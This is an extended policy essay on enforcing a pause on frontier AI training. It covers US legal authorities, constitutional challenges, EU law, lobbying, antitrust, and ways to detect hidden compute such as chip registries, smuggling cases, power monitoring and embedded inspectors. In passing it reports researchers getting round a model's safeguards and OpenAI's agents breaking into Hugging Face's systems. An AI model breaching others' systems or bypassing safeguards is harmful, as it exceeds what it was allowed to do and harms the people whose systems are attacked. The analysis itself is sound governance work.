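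Emergency powers are even less suited to enforcing a pause. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes mostly from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips may need no such transaction, and supporters of a pause often say the danger comes from American companies. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, even though it allows the president to "regulate" imports, so courts seem unlikely to read it broadly. A president also could not simply claim an inherent power to act in a crisis. Harry Truman tried that in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks.

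The remaining option is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country or reach a foreign person inside it. The department can impose the requirement by private letter, and Congress exempted its decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. In June 2026 it sent one to an American AI company.

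### The June 2026 withdrawal order

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, two models it had released only days before. Since the release, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use the model to find and exploit software flaws. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that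 evening.

Anthropic objected that other public models could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the administration had first spent hours begging the company to cooperate. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export-control statute and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

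On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions. More than 100 American organisations and agencies regained access, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). He lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations. In exchange Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, the German broadcaster DW reported. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, according to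 the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The episode shows how quickly the government can force a commercial AI product off the market. One letter made Fable unavailable worldwide in an evening, and no court ruled on the order in the nineteen days before the product came back. The order also influenced OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July it received clearance for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

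No court has ruled on the Commerce Department's legal theory. Mayer Brown identifies two new claims in it. First, Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights (parameters). Second, it treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant Commerce that power, which suggests the department did not already have it. Judges do sometimes rule against the executive in such cases. In August, one found the Pentagon's separate measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless".

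A ban on training would be harder to base on this statute than a ban on access, because a company that trains a model in Virginia with American staff exports nothing. The regulations also cover "in-country" transfers, but only when the use or user changes within a foreign country. Commerce could forbid foreign staff from working on a training run, which would disrupt every large laboratory. But citizens and permanent residents, who do not count as foreign, could continue the work.

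Compliance with the June order was also unusually easy to check, because any customer could see that the models were off. Anthropic had good reason to expect them back soon, whereas a company facing two years without new models would have much more reason to sue. Such an order also wouldn't work on a model whose weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

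### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment is probably the most ambitious ground for a lawsuit against a pause. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program, persuaded federal courts that source code is protected expression because people read it. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines read, and its ruling binds no court today.

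Mark and Scher draw a similar line between training algorithms and model weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but probably not the weights, because nobody reads billions of them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes the same view of weights. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare treats language models as a form of "pure speech", because they model expressive activity. A government restricting pure speech usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most such regulation, argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive what AI systems produce. The legal scholar Peter Salib does not count AI outputs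 as protected speech, but he would give them some of the weaker protection that loudspeakers and other tools for speaking receive.

A compute threshold avoids much of this dispute. A rule against training runs above 10^25 FLOP applies equally to a chatbot and a weather model, whatever either might express. Courts normally give such content-neutral rules intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to substantially serve an important interest. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale or shutdown of a major platform burdened speech, but unanimously upheld it on national security grounds. Challengers would probably cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Compute arguably plays the same role for a language model as ink does for a newspaper. But a judge would first have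 to accept that an AI laboratory resembles a newspaper, and I expect most would be reluctant to do so where the government can show a serious danger.

Capability tests are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Whether a model can "deceive humans", one of the criteria in the Sanders bill, depends on what it tells people, so a court might call the rule content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could survive strict scrutiny, at least for risks such as help with biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

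If AI development counts as speech, a moratorium is harder to defend under the First Amendment than a licensing system that permits some training. A flat prohibition comes close to a classic prior restraint, an order that stops expression before it happens. The government must then show that the harm would be "direct, immediate, and irreparable". A licensing system faces an easier test, provided it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government carries the burden of justifying a refusal. A drafter could reduce the legal risk of a pause by letting developers apply for individual permission while it is in force, with a deadline for the answer. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights because nobody knows whether weights are speech.

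### Property, vagueness and delegation

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. Developers would argue that a pause had taken their chips and half-trained models by making them much less valuable. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) weakens that argument, because the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building near a lake was not automatically a taking. Chips would also keep some value during a pause, since their owners could still use them for inference. But the Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism, and physically confiscating chips would be much closer to a taking than making owners leave them idle. Even if developers won, they would normally receive money and the pause would stay in force. With hundreds of billions of dollars invested in data centres, the potential compensation could still be enough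 to frighten a legislature.

The definitions are more open to a vagueness challenge than the pause itself. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a sentencing clause covering crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A defendant facing twenty years in prison could argue that a ban on AI that exceeds humans "across most domains" is also too vague. Prosecutors would reply that the Sanders bill requires recklessness, which protects people who make honest mistakes, and that large companies can ask the regulator before they act. A threshold in FLOP gives defendants far less to argue about, as long as the law also explains how to count them.

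Opponents would also attack the agency's power to revise the compute threshold. Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, but it may let an agency fill in details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it allowed the attorney general to temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, with criminal penalties for anyone who made or sold them. An agency that lowered the threshold to keep pace with algorithmic progress would be doing something similar, if Congress had told it which dangers to consider.

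### Delay

A developer that expects to lose can still gain by suing, because a judge may suspend a rule while the case continues. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), such an injunction generally protects only the parties that asked for it. One company might go on training while its rivals obeyed, which would give the rivals good reason to sue too. Congress can limit this by sending all challenges to one court with a short deadline, as it did in the TikTok law. Even then, nine months passed between the president's signature and the Supreme Court's decision. Trump then declined to enforce the law for about a year while he arranged a sale, so TikTok kept operating despite losing in court.

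Agency rulemaking can be slow even when nobody sues. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a major rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a fixed compute cap would loosen by a factor of about 4.5 in that time. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies may need roughly another seven months for approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress can waive all these steps, and courts have sometimes let agencies skip public comment for urgent security rules, as they did for pilots' licences after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A pause statute without such waivers would give opponents most of a year before its rules took effect.

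### The European contrast

The EU has firmer authority over finished models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and impose fines. It could do what Lutnick did without stretching an export statute. But the Act excludes research before release, so these powers could keep a model off the European market without stopping anyone from training it.

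A European ban on training would need new legislation, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Companies could argue that the EU lacked the legal power to pass a ban. Most EU technology law relies on the power to improve the single market, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that went beyond that purpose. But in 2004 the court upheld a ban on selling oral tobacco. The treaties also let member governments adopt emergency economic measures without the European Parliament's approval, as they did in the 2022 energy crisis, but nobody has tried to use this power for AI.

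Once the EU had a valid law, lawsuits would probably obstruct a pause less there than in the United States. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects business, expression and research but allows proportionate limits on all three, and European law has no close equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraints. Challenging an EU measure in court also does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension.

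### Lobbying

The industry's largest political committee, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million that year, and it supports candidates who favour light federal rules over differing state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta spent about $26 million on ordinary lobbying in Washington in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

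This spending has had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump instead signed an executive order against such laws and told the Commerce Department to list those it considered "onerous", according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. New York passed a safety law for frontier developers the same month, after negotiations that greatly reduced its fines. Lobbyists have been better at weakening AI laws than at preventing them. A pause is unusually vulnerable to weakening because one lenient definition can exempt most of the projects it was meant to stop.

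The clearest case of last-minute influence concerned a measure far milder than a pause. In May 2026 the White House planned to sign an executive order under which companies could voluntarily show new models to the government up to 90 days before release. The draft contained no penalties or licensing, according to Jones Walker's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026). The administration cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, hours before executives were due in the Oval Office, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders telephoned to object. They publicly complained that the order would slow American companies in competition with China, but Lawfare describes a narrower worry that voluntary review could lead to licensing. Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancellation, with the review window cut to 30 days.

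The objectors got a shorter window, but ten days later they also got something much closer to licensing than the draft they had opposed. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress both describe the result as licensing in practice, though they agree on little else about regulation. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published its framework as of October. Lobbying against written rules does not necessarily leave a company freer, because officials without a written procedure may improvise one in an emergency.

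### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies could in principle pause without being ordered to. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) date to 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research catches up. He also asked for an antitrust waiver, because an agreement to slow down could be illegal.

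The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as unlawful without asking whether it did any good. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. An even closer precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the big American car manufacturers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, which they settled by promising to stop. An AI company could safely slow down on its own, and companies could safely obey a statute or jointly lobby for one, but they would risk breaking the law if they promised one another to pause.

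An antitrust waiver could take several forms. The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to sue, but that would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. An act of Congress would protect the companies fully. A little-used section of the Defense Production Act offers partial protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used this section during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A voluntary slowdown would fit the Act better than an ordered halt, though the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the same purpose. Any waiver should cover only the agreed slowdown, so that companies could not use their meetings to fix prices or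 shut out a new rival.

### The agency that would have to do it

An enforcer would need investigators and trial lawyers, as well as machine-learning engineers who can read training records, data-centre specialists who can compare power use with reported work, and accountants who can trace rented compute through subsidiaries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has the legal staff and criminal investigators, but in 2024 it had fewer than 600 people and a budget of $191 million to police exports of all kinds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also at Commerce, has the technical knowledge. It tests frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no power to restrict them. The Atlantic Council calls it underfunded and says it lacks a confirmed director. Its predecessor started with $10 million in 2024. The EU AI Office had a little over 125 staff in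 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs nearly 3,000 people to oversee fewer than a hundred commercial power reactors and other nuclear sites and materials.

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the improvised decisions of June on a failure to hire experts beforehand, PYMNTS reported. Pay is one obstacle to hiring them, since the ordinary federal scale stops a little below $200,000 and AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. A draft bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would also block for three years any state laws aimed at model development, so California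 and New York could not impose a pause during that time.

The pause in the Sanders bill would end once the new department was ready, so an unfinished agency would have to enforce it throughout. Lending the department investigators from Commerce and the FBI and evaluators from CAISI would help in the early months, when companies would be deciding whether to take the order seriously.

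## Finding forbidden training runs

An enforcer can't see a training run from the street, so they have to infer it from chips (most commonly graphics processing units, or GPUs), invoices, electricity use and what people say. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three problems. The first, escape from the control regime, is forbidden work in a data centre that inspectors already monitor. The second, uncontrolled acquisition, is new chips going to places that nobody monitors. The third, hidden capacity, is existing chips in buildings that nobody has declared. The paper is about treaties, but a government faces the same problems at home, where it can also demand meter readings and fly over any building.

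Koopmanschap and Barten expect escape and acquisition to stay manageable as dangerous runs get smaller, because both involve chips that inspectors already know about. Hidden capacity, however, gets harder to find. In a summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning any mix of chips with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s.

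A cluster of 3,250 H100s can break the Sanders bill's limit of 10^25 FLOP within ninety days, and it is only a third the size of the smallest cluster inspectors could expect to find from outside. The enforcer therefore has to rely mainly on records and people. A higher cap would be much easier to police. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a firm limit on training, and the highest is 10^27 FLOP. A ninety-day run of that size takes about 325,000 H100s, which would be very hard to hide.

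### Registering existing chips

The agency would begin with a census of AI chips. Everyone who owned more than a small number would have to declare each chip's type, serial number and location by a fixed date, and leaving any out would be an offence. Most large operators would probably comply, because their suppliers' invoices would reveal any chips they hadn't declared.

Investigators can already use sales records to trace most frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The chips' locations are less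 well known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites and couldn't subpoena anyone.

The census would have to be quick. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, chips sold in the previous twelve months will make up about 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold. This helps inspectors, because most of the invoices will be recent. But a census that took a year would cover only two-fifths of the capacity in existence by the time it finished, unless the agency also recorded new sales. The agency would also have to count chips from companies other than Nvidia. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

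The main cost is paperwork, and a lower limit on registration keeps that down. MIRI's draft treaty starts at 16 H100s, and a cluster of that size looks harmless. Its rated speed is

16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At 40 per cent of that speed, one cluster would need about 1.6 × 10^9 seconds, or 50 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. If 200 such clusters shared the work perfectly, they would need three months. Over ordinary internet connections they would lose a lot of time waiting for one another, but even at a quarter of the ideal speed they would finish in a year. A limit on single clusters therefore would not stop a developer that can afford 200 of them, unless the law adds together all the clusters working on the same job. Inspectors would then need network traffic, purchase records or a technician's testimony to show that the clusters were working together.

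### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The agency would record each chip as it left the factory and require a report at every transfer until somebody installed it in a registered data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this a chain of custody. The United States does not control TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but it can regulate imports and the American companies that design most of the chips.

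Tracking chips would add little work for manufacturers, who already know what they make and who buys it. Resellers would have more work, and deliveries would slow down. Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking stops working, and they doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. Tracking is weakest between the factory and the data centre, where smugglers have been diverting chips since the United States restricted exports to China.

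### What smugglers have managed to hide

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity but only about 3 per cent of the world's, so export controls kept most chips out of smugglers' hands. That is still a large leak for a pause with a fixed compute threshold, because 660,000 H100s could carry out about 200 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, each taking ninety days.

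Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the rest by assuming a median detection rate of 25 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It checked the result against a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and their sales. An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Customs data also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

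The largest prosecution shows how an audit can fail. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips, as reported in the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The indictment says that a company in South-East Asia was used to place orders worth $2.5 billion, and that at least $510 million of the servers went on to China. The FBI says the defendants forged documents and set up fake equipment for the auditors to count. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

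Investigators can be slow even when they suspect the right company. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, but large shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary continued for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the department's permission for the shipments. By late 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

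The Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Some cases are small. CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S. in scheme to export AI chips* describes one from November 2025, in which prosecutors said that four people had exported 400 older A100 chips in two shipments and that officers had stopped two more shipments.

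Hiding chips inside the United States would be harder in some ways than hiding them in China. Dealers in China can resell smuggled chips openly, because Chinese law allows it, and American inspectors cannot enter the data centres that buy them. An evader in the United States would have to run the chips for months in a place that investigators could search with a warrant. But a company that already owned the chips would not need to move them across a border, where smugglers often get caught.

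Inspectors could deal with bogus servers by testing chips as well as counting them. A chip with a built-in secret key can answer a message in a way no dummy can imitate. The delay before the answer also shows roughly where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips. Amodei supports the act, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Many chips already in use were not designed for these tests, so inspectors would still need to visit them.

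### Cloud customers and large jobs

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider. Cloud providers would therefore have to find out who each large customer is, who owns it and how much compute it uses across all its accounts, and report any job above a set size. A provider can do much of this without reading the customer's data. A conventional training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load on a service that answers users' questions rises and falls over the day.

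The Commerce Department introduced a rule of this kind on 19 November 2026, aimed at companies from China and other listed countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources or workloads.

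Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customers is a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule came late. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and said the department had left this route open despite warnings.

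A pause would need a similar duty for domestic customers, since the rule does not cover an American developer that rents chips in Ohio. Providers would have to pay for the checks, and the government could learn the size and timing of customers' projects. An evader might spread its work over several providers under different names, so the agency would have to combine the providers' reports. The duty is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company, as with Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself.

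Inspectors can check a developer's report of a declared run by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. An inspector picks a stretch at random, runs it again and checks whether the result matches the saved copy. This uses only a small share of the original compute, but it can't detect runs that the developer never declared.

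### Electricity and satellite pictures

Undeclared data centres still need power and cooling. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with the time each would take to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building | 29 days |
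| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The figure of 10,000 comes largely from one experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors might find smaller sites with more effort. They also say an owner might be able to hide 10,000 H100-equivalents or even more, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Newer chips also make evasion easier, because Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s for roughly 1.4 times the power, so the same 10 megawatts supports a larger run.

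Electricity records are easy to collect because utilities already have them. Training produces a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Chinese officials had to track down cryptocurrency mines after banning them. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mines in 2024, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every unexplained 10-megawatt load in the country, but not every 0.1-megawatt load, because millions of businesses use roughly that much power.

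An owner can also avoid the utility's meter by generating power on site, though generators need fuel deliveries or a gas pipeline. A large company has less need for these measures because it can run a forbidden job in a known data centre, where the electricity bill looks the same as before.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Catching that kind of evasion requires access to the company's internal records. An embedded evaluator with almost as much access as an employee could compare the registered chips with the logs of what they ran, look for training that the company had recorded as inference, and ask engineers what they were working on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to AI companies and could read their internal messages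 and work logs. The article argues that governments could begin now, without waiting years for better monitoring technology.

Anthropic has come closest to granting this kind of access. In October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received office space, company computers and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may remove certain material, such as customer data and details of model design, but METR can say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports. No other evaluator has this level of access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish.

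Outsiders learned from METR's work there that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The evidence included unreleased Anthropic models. But Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, including the analysis of what might slow this progress. Redactions would matter less under a legal pause, because the inspectors would report to the government and could show it everything.

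OpenAI has not given the access it promised. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire give much less access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest in reinforcement learning. Transluce has six weeks to study a set of safety tests. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI decides which employees they may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, said Sydney Von Arx,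 who founded the research group Nightingale.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It provides source code, training data and unreleased models when an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is more access than it gave before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools. In a separate pilot that summer, staff escorted two evaluators around the premises, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators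 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The November terms may be adequate for studying how a model behaves, but they would be useless for enforcing a pause, because an evaluator who sees one agreed run cannot tell whether there are others. A pause law would need to give inspectors the complete job logs for every cluster, the right to speak privately to any employee and the right to arrive unannounced.

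Half a dozen inspectors at each company would cost very little compared with a training run. The companies worry more that inspectors will carry secrets to a rival. A law could reduce that risk with criminal penalties for leaks and a waiting period before inspectors take jobs in the industry. Inspectors also need to be independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays for the work and that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should assess it.

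Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks, but those examiners do not catch everything. About 65 were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders in London lost roughly $6 billion, and the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports to the regulator. Inspectors who work inside a company can still miss a great deal if they depend on the company to choose the documents they see.

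### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees can report things that inspectors did not think to ask about. The best comparison is probably with financial crime, where governments pay for information. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told American officials how the bank helped clients hide money. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts, breaking with a long tradition of Swiss bank secrecy. The tax authority later paid Birkenfeld $104 million. He also went to prison for his part in the scheme, which may have deterred other well-informed people who shared some of the guilt. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and has awarded them more than $2 billion since 2011.

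Rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in a 2010 paper. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often entitles them to a share of what the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways too, but the gap is large.

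An AI company's staff would need a similar incentive, because many of them hold shares worth millions that could lose their value if the company were caught. A forbidden run usually produces no stolen money to share, so the law could pay a percentage of the fine or of the value of the confiscated chips. For example, 3,250 H100s are worth about $80 million at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by several smuggling cases, and a reward of a fifth would be about $16 million. The law would also have to override confidentiality agreements and protect staff who had taken part in the run, as the "safe harbor" in MIRI's draft treaty does for researchers. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project, and Mowshowitz warns that this could discourage others from talking to evaluators.

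Large secret projects are the most likely to be reported. If each person who knows about a run has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a run known to 200 people has a 98 per cent chance of being reported that year, and one known to ten people has an 18 per cent chance. The true chances are probably lower, because colleagues influence one another and an evader would choose loyal ones. The agency would also receive mistaken and malicious tips, including some from rivals, and would need enough engineers to sort through them quickly.

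### Chips that run models but cannot train them

All these methods involve monitoring chips that could be used for training. In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed that factories stop making such chips. Three of them, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described this "hardwired pause" in Mint. Factories would instead make chips with one approved model's design and parameters built into the circuits. These chips can run the model quickly but are useless for training, because their parameters are fixed. Governments would gradually retire the older chips. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

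The proposal would leave inspectors with fewer dangerous chips to watch each year, and companies could keep selling AI services. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes along, a drawback that a pause would remove.

The professors acknowledge that governments would still need a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of the factories. They also acknowledge that developers whose models went into the chips could become protected monopolists unless regulators controlled their prices, and that the United States and China might lose patience with the arrangement.

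Another objection is that nobody could correct a fault in the built-in parameters, so a newly discovered weakness might mean replacing the hardware or adding filters around it. Retiring the old chips would also be expensive. At $25,000 each, the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counts worldwide are worth about $500 billion, and American owners forced to give theirs up could claim compensation.

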